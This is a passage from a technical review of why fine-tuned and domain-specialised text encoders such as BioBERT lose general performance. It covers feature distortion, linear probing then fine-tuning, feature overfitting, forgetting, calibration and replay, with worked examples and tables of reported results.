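Training stops when the model gets its one example right, which means $vb_1 = 1$. Substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ and $b_2^2 = 0.5$ gives $v^2 - 1/v^2 = -0.5$. The positive solution is $v = 0.884$, so $b_1 = 1.132$.

| Method | Head | Encoder | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |
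| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer for (0, 1) is 1, but fine-tuning gives 0.625. Getting 1 requires a head of 1.414, and the head stopped growing at 0.884 because fine-tuning fitted the training example partly by enlarging $b_1$. Linear probing keeps the encoder fixed, so it can fit the training example only by enlarging the head. This brings the head to 1.414, which also gives the correct answer for (0, 1), an input that was not in the training data.

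### The lower bound on error

The general proof follows the same lines. The encoder never changes on inputs outside the training directions, so the model can be accurate there only if the head comes close to $v_\star$. A head that starts far from $v_\star$ must therefore change a lot. The matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant during training, like the difference in the example, so a large change in the head forces a large change in the encoder. That change affects only the training directions, where the new features no longer suit $v_\star$, so the model ends up wrong either on inputs in those directions or on inputs outside them.

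Kumar and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on $L_{\text{ood}}$, the mean squared error on out-of-distribution inputs, at every time $t$ during fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The error must be large if the head starts far from the ideal one, the pretrained features are good, and those features depend on directions that are missing from the training data. The last column of the table gives each value in the worked example, assuming the two numbers in the test inputs vary independently and equally.

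| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ | How much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least | 1 |
| $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ | How far the directions the encoder uses, $R_0$, overlap with those missing from training, $S^\perp$, in the worst case | 0.707 |
| $k$ | Number of features | 1 |
| $\varphi$ | Error of the starting head, with $\varphi^2 = \lvert(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\rvert$ | 2 |
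| $\lVert w_\star\rVert$ | Size of the true rule, $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ | 1.414 |
| $\epsilon$ | Error of the pretrained encoder | 0 |

These values give a lower bound of about 0.24, and the actual root error after fine-tuning is 0.375. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is more useful for seeing what the error depends on than for estimating its size. Starting from a random head instead of a zero head does not help much, because a random head of any size usually has a large error too.

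The minus sign before $\epsilon$ means that worse pretrained features lower the bound, because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning can cancel. Suppose pretraining had produced the encoder (0.6, 0.8). For the input (0, 1), linear probing would give 1.33 and fine-tuning 0.73, so fine-tuning would be slightly closer to 1. With the encoder (0.8, 0.6), linear probing would give 0.75 and fine-tuning 0.51, so linear probing would be closer.

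Linear probing has a clear advantage on out-of-distribution inputs only when the pretrained features are good. Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal one, linear probing's error on these inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

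### Early stopping and training the head first

Early stopping, a common remedy for overfitting, halts training when accuracy on held-out data begins to fall. It doesn't help in the worked example because the error on (0, 1) never rises. The head grows steadily from 0 to 0.884, so the answer for (0, 1) climbs from 0 to 0.625 and is closest to 1 at the end. Stopping when the head reaches 0.5 would give 0.43 for the training input and 0.35 for (0, 1). More generally, no stopping point avoids the lower bound, because it holds throughout training.

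A better starting head helps. In linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), the developer first trains the head with the encoder frozen, then trains both together. In the example, the first stage brings the head to 1.414. The error on the training input is then zero, so the gradient is also zero, and the second stage changes nothing, leaving the answer for (0, 1) at 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove this result for perfect pretrained features, a case where linear probing alone would have been enough. For imperfect features, they argue only informally that the encoder should change less if the head starts closer to the right values. They could not prove an upper limit on the error.

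### Results on images

In 2022 Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50 networks. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten sets of images from other sources. One classifier was trained on sketches, then tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects.

| Method | In-domain accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
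| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution datasets, by 18 to 24 points on three of them and by less than 6 on the other five. Fine-tuning did better on the two datasets whose creators had tried to replicate the original training images. It also did better, by 71% to 66%, on a set of animal photographs when Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network. Both exceptions fit the theory, which requires good features and a large difference between training and test data.

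Even when early stopping had the unfair advantage of using the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning improved only to 61.3, well below linear probing at 67.1.

Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The in-domain features moved farther, as predicted, but the OOD features moved almost 90% as far. In the linear model, the features of inputs wholly outside the training directions do not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did.

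### The size of the head

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) studied language encoders, which are far from linear, using the neural tangent kernel. This approximation treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on one text changes the output for another.

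Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of text $x$ and $V_0$ the head's weights when fine-tuning begins. The approximate changes after one pass over the training texts $x_i$ are

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta\sum_i \left(P(x, x_i) + V_0\,\Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top\right)\delta_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for $x_i$. The kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly a step on $x_i$ moves the features of $x$. The term $P$ is the part of the output change that comes from training the head.

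The head appears once in the first equation and twice in the second, so with a head ten times larger, the same step would move the features ten times as far but change the output a hundred times as much. The network could therefore reach a given change in output while moving its features only a tenth as far. Linear probing helps by shrinking the prediction gaps $\delta_i$ and enlarging the head.

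For a linear encoder, the kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$ is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, so it is zero when they are orthogonal. This gives Kumar and colleagues' result that features don't change for inputs orthogonal to the training data. In a transformer such as RoBERTa, even unrelated texts pass through the same weights, so the kernel can be nonzero and training on one text can change the features of another.

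Tomihari and Sato's measurements on RoBERTa fit this account. On RTE, the small inference task from GLUE, linear probing increased the size of the head from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. Fine-tuning then moved the features by 21.2 with an ordinary head and 3.3 with a linear-probed one. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the distances were 22.3 and 2.3. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the heads before fine-tuning, and larger heads generally led to smaller feature changes. Large heads can make a classifier overconfident, but dividing its outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data largely corrected this on RTE.

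The kernel only roughly approximates real training, since it assumes a single pass and small changes in the weights. Classifying texts with the kernel itself is one way to test the approximation. On CB, an inference task with 225 training examples, the kernels for fine-tuning and LP-FT scored 79.8% and 86.3%, close to the real models' 81.4% and 84.6%. On RTE, the kernels scored 53.0% and 51.2%, little better than guessing, while the real models scored 74.7% and 76.8%. The RTE kernels used only 250 of more than 2,000 training examples, which may explain part of the gap.

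### Results on text

If feature distortion greatly reduces a language model's accuracy, LP-FT should score clearly higher on unfamiliar text than fine-tuning does. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa to judge sentiment in 3,000 Amazon reviews, then tested it on DynaSent (a general sentiment benchmark), SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews). The scores are average accuracies over five runs.

| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 | OOD average |
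|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |

Linear probing scored lowest on all three OOD collections, the reverse of the usual result on images. This is consistent with the theorem, which favours linear probing only when the pretrained features already suit the task. RoBERTa learned to predict masked words, and its features evidently need some adjustment before a simple head can use them. Even without a change of domain, linear probing averaged 66.3 on eight GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, compared with 75.4 for fine-tuning and 76.3 for LP-FT.

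The small advantage of LP-FT is harder to reconcile with a large role for feature distortion. Fine-tuning moved the features of Amazon reviews by an average of 19.4 and those of the other three collections by 16.8 to 18.4. LP-FT reduced this movement by a factor of seven or more, to between 1.9 and 2.5 for all four collections, but it raised OOD accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

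LP-FT also made almost no difference when Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa to label the role of each sentence in clinical trial abstracts. Fine-tuning scored 87.1% and LP-FT 87.0%, though they tested only on other abstracts of the same kind.

A second experiment gave similar results. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, trained RoBERTa separately on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested every model on all five. Across the 20 combinations with different training and test datasets, fine-tuning averaged 86.7% and LP-FT averaged 87.4%. LP-FT was ahead in 17 of the 20, so the benefit is probably real. It also gained about half a point when the training and test datasets were the same, so only a small part of the improvement is specific to unfamiliar text. However, all five datasets contain film or product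 reviews, and a larger change of domain might show a larger benefit.

Raman and colleagues also tried fine-tuning without a new head. They added a phrase such as "This movie is" followed by a mask, and used RoBERTa's existing masked-word layer to choose between words like "great" and "terrible". This averaged 89.2% on the same 20 combinations, 2.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no gain on familiar data. Adding a new head seems to worsen performance on unfamiliar text, and training the head first recovers only part of the loss. Raman and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to the closer match between the new task and RoBERTa's original training.

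### Tasks that need new features

LP-FT works perfectly in the worked example because the encoder already has the one feature the task needs. Specialised text often requires new features, such as the genetic sense of "promoter". *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this case in a small nonlinear network that starts with all but one of the features it needs and has to learn the last during fine-tuning.

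When one feature is missing, linear probing cannot find the right head and compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. These weights have to change again when full fine-tuning begins and the new feature develops. The existing features shift along with them, so training the head first only delays the distortion.

Boursier and Flammarion simulated a network with 20 existing features and one new one, using 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well at first, but its test error later rose, and it ended up distorting the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Making the head learn much faster than the lower layers throughout training caused almost no distortion. But Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT beat a faster-learning head on their animal photographs, so the best choice probably depends on how much the encoder still has to learn.

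The relative size of the layers' weights also matters in another simplified model. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own chain of weights. Starting the earlier layers with smaller weights let fine-tuning both reuse and refine old features, which helped on tasks that needed only some of the features from pretraining.

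### Where the theorem applies to encoders

Kumar and colleagues' theorem concerns a model that learns one task with a new head and then uses the same head on different inputs. An inference classifier trained on scientific sentence pairs and applied to everyday ones closely matches this setup. Most of the losses measured for specialised encoders arose in other ways.

BioBERT, for example, learned by predicting masked words. Continued pretraining of this kind normally keeps the output layer from the original training, so it does not start with the badly wrong head that the theorem depends on. It also uses far more data. BioBERT trained on billions of words, far more than its 110 million weights, and this may leave few directions unchanged.

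GLUE tests then retrain the encoder with a new head. In the worked example, suppose a tester keeps the fine-tuned encoder fixed at (1.132, 0.707) and fits a new head to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best head is 1.03, which gives answers of 1.17 and 0.73 and removes only 28% of the squared error. If an encoder has more features, a new head may correct the answers completely, as in the earlier example where it rescaled one of two numbers. If the tester retrains the encoder as well, both answers can reach 1. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect BioBERT's losses on GLUE, where some tasks supply hundreds of thousands of general examples.

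Cosine similarity compares embeddings directly, without a head, so no later layer can correct uneven changes to the features. But in the linear model, two texts that lie wholly outside the training directions would keep the same vectors, and so the same cosine. ChEmbed's drop in general search performance must therefore have come from vectors that changed.

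## Do text encoders overfit to the features of their domain, or is something else lost?

Overfitting to domain features probably explains part of the performance that specialised encoders lose on general text, but most of the evidence comes from small classification tasks. The losses that remain after retraining look more like partial forgetting, and those in direct tests of search and similarity look more like changes in how the encoder arranges its embeddings.

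### A cue that works in only one field

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same kind. Feature overfitting is harder to notice because the model learns a cue that works on new text from the same field but fails on text where the cue means something else.

The word "negative" has different connotations in different domains. In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) studied pathology reports on removed prostates, where a "negative" margin means there is no tumour at the inked outer surface of the tissue, which is good news for the patient. In a film review or a company report, "negative" is usually bad news.

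Suppose a developer trains a classifier to separate reassuring clinical sentences from worrying ones, and 95 of every 100 sentences containing "negative" are reassuring. If the classifier has no other evidence, the best weight for the word is the logarithm of the odds:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

Suppose that only 10 of every 100 general sentences containing "negative" are good news. The best weight for the word in general text would then be ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2. The clinical classifier would be correct on 95% of new clinical sentences containing the word but only 10% of general ones, and a test on held-out clinical text would not reveal the errors on general text.

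An encoder can do better by using context to distinguish "negative margins" from "negative feedback". But clinical training does little to preserve this distinction, because the everyday use almost never appears in the training data. The head may learn to rely on the word alone, or the encoder itself may lose the distinction. A new head could fix the first problem but not the second.

Other explanations for a loss on general text predict different patterns.

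| Explanation | What goes wrong | Where the loss should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | The model memorises its training examples | New text from the same field |
| Feature overfitting | The model relies on cues that hold only in its field | Text where those cues mislead |
| Feature distortion | Features change unevenly, so one head no longer suits all texts | Unfamiliar text, even without a misleading cue |
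| Miscalibrated outputs | Scores shift towards the answers seen in training | Answers that were rare or absent in training |
| Forgetting | Training overwrites information the encoder once held | Earlier tasks, even with a new head |

Researchers often use "catastrophic forgetting" for any large drop in performance on earlier tasks, whatever the cause. In the table, "forgetting" refers only to cases where the encoder has lost the information itself.

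### Domain cues in small datasets

Choi and Ko (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning for low-resource NLP*, make the most direct case for feature overfitting. They analysed language models fine-tuned on few examples and concluded that the models overfit the salient features of that data, especially domain-specific ones. They then designed a training method that reduces the influence of domain information on the embeddings. It combines adversarial learning, which typically trains an encoder to make the domain hard for a second classifier to identify, with metric-based learning, which adjusts distances between embeddings. They report better performance on several kinds of out-of-distribution text and comparable performance on text like the training data.

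One would expect this improvement if domain cues had been causing errors, but the evidence is indirect because extra training objectives can also help in other ways, such as by keeping the encoder closer to its original state.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to encoders like BioBERT. A classifier trained on a few hundred examples can succeed with one or two shortcuts. BioBERT was trained to predict missing words in billions of words of text, which requires many features, so a single accidental cue would not help it much. It could still learn patterns that hold only in research papers.

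An earlier explanation attributes overfitting to general features instead. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson argue in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* that a pretrained encoder supplies many features irrelevant to any one task, and that a model with little training data can overfit as a result. Their remedy is to suppress the irrelevant features. This may well help with the chosen task, but it could make the encoder less useful for other tasks, to which those features may be essential.

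### PubMedBERT and a rare cancer grade

Hsu and colleagues' experiment seems at first to show that an encoder trained only on specialised text overfits more easily. They fine-tuned five encoders to extract facts from 2,907 pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco. The hardest task was extracting the primary Gleason grade, a measure of how aggressive a tumour is. The grade was 3 in 67% of the reports, 4 in 30% and 5 in only 3%.

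They tested each encoder both frozen, with only a new output layer trained, and fully fine-tuned. The F1 scores below weight each grade equally and are averages over three runs. Clinical BioBERT is the ClinicalBERT described earlier, and TNLR is a general encoder from Microsoft.

| Encoder | Pretraining text | F1, frozen | F1, fine-tuned | Accuracy on grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | 37.1 | 85.8 | 100 |
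| TNLR | General | 27.1 | 76.3 | 100 |
| BioBERT | General, then biomedical | 34.0 | 93.3 | 94 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, biomedical, then clinical | 34.1 | 95.9 | 100 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only | 38.7 | 77.0 | 67 |

PubMedBERT had the highest score when frozen and one of the lowest after fine-tuning. Its features separated the three grades cleanly on the training reports but mixed them on the test reports. Hsu and colleagues conclude that PubMedBERT overfitted to the rare grade, and that general pretraining text made BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT less prone to overfitting.

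This conclusion rests on little data. The test set was 11% of the reports, so it contained only about ten with grade 5, and PubMedBERT's 67% corresponds to about three mistakes. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of F1 was 12 points for PubMedBERT and 16 for BERT. The frozen scores are also weak evidence about the quality of the features, since a BERT with random weights scored 33.9.

General pretraining text also cannot be the whole explanation. TNLR was pretrained on a larger and more varied general corpus than BERT but had the lowest F1 after fine-tuning. It identified every grade-5 report but misclassified 13% of the grade-4 ones.

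A second test used 6,990 clinical sentence pairs from MedNLI. With balanced labels, PubMedBERT scored 83% and Clinical BioBERT 73%. When Hsu and colleagues gave the labels the same 67:30:3 split as the Gleason grades, PubMedBERT dropped to 71%, while Clinical BioBERT scored 76%. Both encoders got only 4% of the rarest label right, and the gap came from the middle label, where PubMedBERT scored 34% and Clinical BioBERT 62%. Clinical BioBERT had also trained on hospital notes, the kind of text MedNLI is drawn from, so its advantage may have little to do with general text.

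Imbalance probably hurts PubMedBERT in some settings. But both tests used new examples from the same source as the training data, so they measured ordinary overfitting, not whether an encoder relies on clinical cues that fail in general text. Tinn and colleagues also found that a domain vocabulary and domain pretraining make fine-tuning on small biomedical datasets more robust, which is nearly the opposite conclusion.

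### Information that a classifier discards

Fine-tuning can also remove information that a task does not need. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured this by asking whether a classifier's features still reveal that a text is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight datasets and calculated how far each new text lay from the nearest category in the training data:

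$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $z$ is the text's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average vector for category $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the training vectors vary. A text counts as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts fell below it, then counted how many unfamiliar texts also did.

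Some of the unfamiliar texts came from a different source but had the same categories, such as full-length film reviews for a classifier trained on single sentences. Others came from the same source but belonged to new categories. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the detector missed.

| Features | Different source | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 29.9 | 70.7 |
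| Fine-tuned | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned after training the head first | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuned with an added contrastive loss | 51.7 | 37.6 |

Fine-tuning made new categories easier to detect but new sources much harder to detect. The clearest case was the classifier trained on single sentences from film reviews. These sentences average 19 tokens, while full reviews average 230. With RoBERTa's original features, the detector missed almost none of the full reviews, but after fine-tuning it missed 91% of them. BERT and the larger RoBERTa showed the same trade-off.

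Chen and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict two general properties from the sentence vector: the sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The probes became less accurate as fine-tuning continued, while accuracy on sentiment rose. Methods meant to preserve the original features improved detection but did not come close to restoring it.

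If fine-tuning had only rescaled the features, or applied any other invertible linear change equally to every vector, $\Sigma$ would have changed to match and all the distances would have stayed the same. To produce this result, fine-tuning must have either treated the two sources differently or nearly removed some information from the vectors. Hsu and colleagues found signs of such a loss in their pathology classifiers. After fine-tuning, two directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in the 768-dimensional final classification vector.

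Losing information is a different problem from relying on a misleading cue. A sentiment classifier doesn't need sentence length, and ignoring it may even help with longer reviews. The results also seem to conflict with Choi and Ko's account, in which embeddings carry too much domain information. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning removed much of the information that distinguished one source from another. The two findings can both hold, because a classifier may keep a few domain cues that predict its labels and discard the rest. The discarded information is more likely to matter for search or clustering.

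### What BERT keeps after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues found that the vectors of individual words lost little information after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on one task at a time, froze it, and trained probes to predict eight linguistic properties. For six of these, the table gives the original F1 score, the change after each kind of fine-tuning, and the change when the network has random weights instead.

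| Property | BERT | Inference (MNLI) | Questions (SQuAD) | Grammatical parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Type of named entity | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −10.0 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
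| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Across all eight properties and three tasks, 21 of the 24 scores fell, mostly by less than two points and never by more than three. Scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so many of the drops could be noise. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information.

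They also compared the arrangement of the vectors before and after fine-tuning. For 5,000 words in context, they calculated the cosine between every pair of vectors in the original BERT and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of cosines. A correlation of 1 would mean the arrangement had not changed. After training on MNLI, the correlation in the second-to-last layer was still 0.84 for Wikipedia text, but considerably lower for text like the training data.

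Feature distortion predicts this uneven change. Wholesale forgetting would also have damaged the representations of Wikipedia text, and probe scores would have fallen by far more than one or two points. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar text is also sharper here than in Tomihari and Sato's measurements, where RoBERTa's features moved almost as far for unfamiliar reviews as for familiar ones. Their method measures how far the features move, while the one used here measures how much their arrangement changes. If many vectors shift in the same direction, each one moves a long way but their arrangement changes much less.

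Merchant and colleagues' results conflict less with Chen and colleagues' than they seem to, because the two studies probed different vectors. Chen and colleagues probed a single vector for the whole text, which fine-tuning had changed to hold the answer to one question, while Merchant and colleagues probed the vectors of words and phrases, which serve many purposes. An encoder could easily keep most of its linguistic information in its word vectors while losing much of it from the vector for the whole text.

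The reassuring result is limited because MNLI and SQuAD are general tasks, so BERT never specialised in a narrow field, and its training was short compared with BioBERT's. A trained probe, like a new head, can also succeed where comparing embeddings directly by cosine similarity would fail.

### A case that looks like forgetting

Continued pretraining on a narrow corpus can do far more damage. *DPRK-BERT* (2021) describes a Korean encoder trained further on North Korean text. The table compares its accuracy at predicting masked words with that of a general Korean encoder and a version trained with a penalty meant to limit forgetting.

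| Encoder | North Korean text | South Korean text |
|---|---|---|
| KR-BERT (general Korean) | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| DPRK-BERT | 82.4 | 25.8 |
| DPRK-BERT with penalty | 68.4 | 45.3 |

DPRK-BERT got only half as many South Korean words right as KR-BERT. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting after excessive fine-tuning without regularisation. The model's high score on North Korean text suggests that the corpus is repetitive. An encoder that learns to expect stock phrases will often guess wrongly on other text. This would be a form of feature overfitting, but it would produce the same test results as forgetting.

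Masked-word prediction tests an encoder without retraining it, so it cannot show whether the encoder has overfitted to its domain or lost something else. Gururangan and colleagues' specialised versions of RoBERTa also became worse at predicting words in other fields, but after retraining they did almost as well as the original on several tasks. The South Korean sentences used to test DPRK-BERT came from an inference dataset, so some of its drop in performance may also reflect a change of genre.

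### Good features with biased scores

A classifier can appear to have forgotten something when only its final scores are wrong. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed this with images in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*. They took networks that recognised many kinds of object in photographs and fine-tuned them on drawings or other new styles, using only half the object classes. On two collections of sketches and other artwork, average accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

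The features for those classes had improved. Mai and colleagues classified each image by the nearest class average, which bypasses the network's output layer. By this measure, accuracy on the missing classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. The network's features still distinguished the missing classes from one another, but the network gave all of them low scores compared with the classes it had just been trained on.

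Suppose a network trains on sketches of dogs but sees none of trucks or buses. Given a sketch of a truck, it might score truck at 5, bus at 3 and dog at 6. It correctly ranks truck above bus but still answers "dog". Adding 2 to the score of every missing class raises truck to 7 and bus to 5, so the network now answers "truck".

With the best such constant, which Mai and colleagues chose using the test data, accuracy on the missing classes rose from 3.5% to 47.6%, while accuracy on the others fell from 81.3% to 73.6%. Two methods that used only the training data reached 30.5% and 54.0%, both above the original network's 23.8%.

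The features improved less when the fine-tuning classes were few or closely related, for instance when a network trained only on dogs had to recognise vehicles. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, with which most BERT-style encoders are trained, also needed small learning rates to avoid damaging the features. A narrow text corpus combined with a high learning rate could therefore give a worse result than these image experiments suggest.

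Score bias could still explain some of the drop in performance in text classifiers that keep their old output layer. The question-answering models that kept giving long answers when tested on SQuAD again are a similar case.

A constant shift in cosine scores cannot explain losses in search or sentence similarity, because it leaves the order of the results unchanged, and nDCG and Spearman correlation depend only on order. It also cannot explain BioBERT's losses on GLUE, because the tester replaces the output layer.

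### Does longer pretraining make a model fragile?

The amount of pretraining may affect how easily fine-tuning damages a model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a text generator with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was up to 3% worse on a test of that skill and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining.

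They also trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

A simple linear network shows why this can happen. The network has two layers and learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the error. It also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The net change in error is

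$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 2, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the error by 3 despite the noise, but learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain to be learned, and learning them makes the disturbed network worse even though the undisturbed one keeps improving.

BERT could in principle be subject to catastrophic overtraining. It is close in size to the largest of Springer and colleagues' small models, and it trained on about 130 billion words, counting 40 passes over a 3.3-billion-word corpus. But BERT saw the same text repeatedly and predicted masked words, while Springer and colleagues studied text generators. They also did not find the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens.

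The software-engineering encoders allow a rough test of whether more pretraining makes a model more fragile, since ModernBERT had far more pretraining than BERT. After specialisation, the larger ModernBERT lost more on SuperGLUE than the larger BERT, but the smaller ModernBERT lost less than the smaller BERT. There is no consistent sign that more pretraining led to larger losses, though these encoders also differ in many other ways.

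### Which explanation fits which loss?

Partial forgetting best fits the losses that remain after retraining. Retraining on a task as large as MNLI would remove a biased score or a misleading cue in an old head, yet BioBERT still loses a point or two there. More likely, biomedical training weakened some features that general tasks need, and retraining rebuilt most of them. The 20-point loss on CoLA suggests that some features are much harder to rebuild than others. Fragility from long pretraining could make these losses larger, but it would not by itself explain why performance drops so much more on grammar than on similarity.

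Feature overfitting may still have caused some of the forgetting. If an encoder adapts to the language of research papers and stops using distinctions that matter in other domains, it is both overfitting and forgetting.

Changes in the arrangement of embeddings, such as ChEmbed's reshuffled neighbours, explain direct losses in search and similarity better than overfitting does. Overfitting to chemistry is a weaker explanation for ChEmbed's results because the model's clustering scores fell more on chemistry texts than on general ones.

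The case for feature overfitting is strongest when a classifier is applied to new text with its classification head unchanged. Biased scores and distortion are also plausible there, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

An experiment with natural language inference classifiers could test whether text encoders overfit to the features of their domain or lose something else. A researcher would train an encoder and head on MNLI, continue training a copy on the clinical pairs in MedNLI, which has the same three labels, and test the copy on MNLI again. The researcher would then try several repairs on the damaged copy and compare it with copies trained differently.

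| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Miscalibrated outputs | Adding a constant to each label's score restores most of the accuracy |
| Feature overfitting | Clinical training in which words like "negative" appear equally often with every label causes much less damage |
| Feature distortion | Balancing those words makes little difference, but a new head on the frozen encoder recovers much of the loss |
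| Forgetting | A new head recovers little, and the whole encoder needs retraining on many general examples |
| Fragility from long pretraining | Random changes to the weights, equal in size to those from clinical training, do similar damage |

Training another copy on an equal number of new general pairs would show how much of the loss comes from clinical text and how much from further training of any kind. More than one explanation may be right, in which case each repair would recover part of the loss.

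Search models need a slightly different test because they have no head. The researcher could freeze a specialised model such as ChEmbed and learn a single linear transformation of its embeddings from general question–passage pairs, then do the same for the original model. If the specialised model then performed as well as the original, its embeddings would still contain the information needed for general search, but in a form that cosine similarity did not capture before the transformation.

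## Which methods keep general performance while the encoder specialises?

Several methods keep most of an encoder's general performance with little reduction in its specialised scores. After one pass of biomedical training, elastic weight consolidation removed about 90% of the drop in RoBERTa's scores on general tasks it was retrained on, and replay removed about 40%. For search models, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovers much of the lost performance without further training. None of the main comparisons includes sentence similarity results, so it is unclear which method protects it best.

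### Replay

Replay mixes some general text into the specialised training. The loss then has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the masked-word loss on the specialised text, $L_{\text{old}}$ is that loss on general text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the general text counts. If a change to the weights would lower the biomedical loss by 0.2 and raise the general loss by 0.5, ordinary continued pretraining would make that change. With $\lambda = 1$ the total loss would rise by 0.3, so training would not make it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the total would still fall by 0.15, so weak replay prevents only the worst damage.

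The extra computation depends on how much general text the developer adds. Arumae and colleagues sampled 0.1%, 1% or 10% of a general corpus of 18 billion tokens and mixed the sample into every batch in proportion to its size. A 1% sample would fill only about 4% of each batch. In *Continual Domain-Tuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Rongali, Jagannatha and colleagues (2020) used $\lambda = 0.1$ and added a batch of Wikipedia text as large as the domain batch at every step, which roughly doubled the computation.

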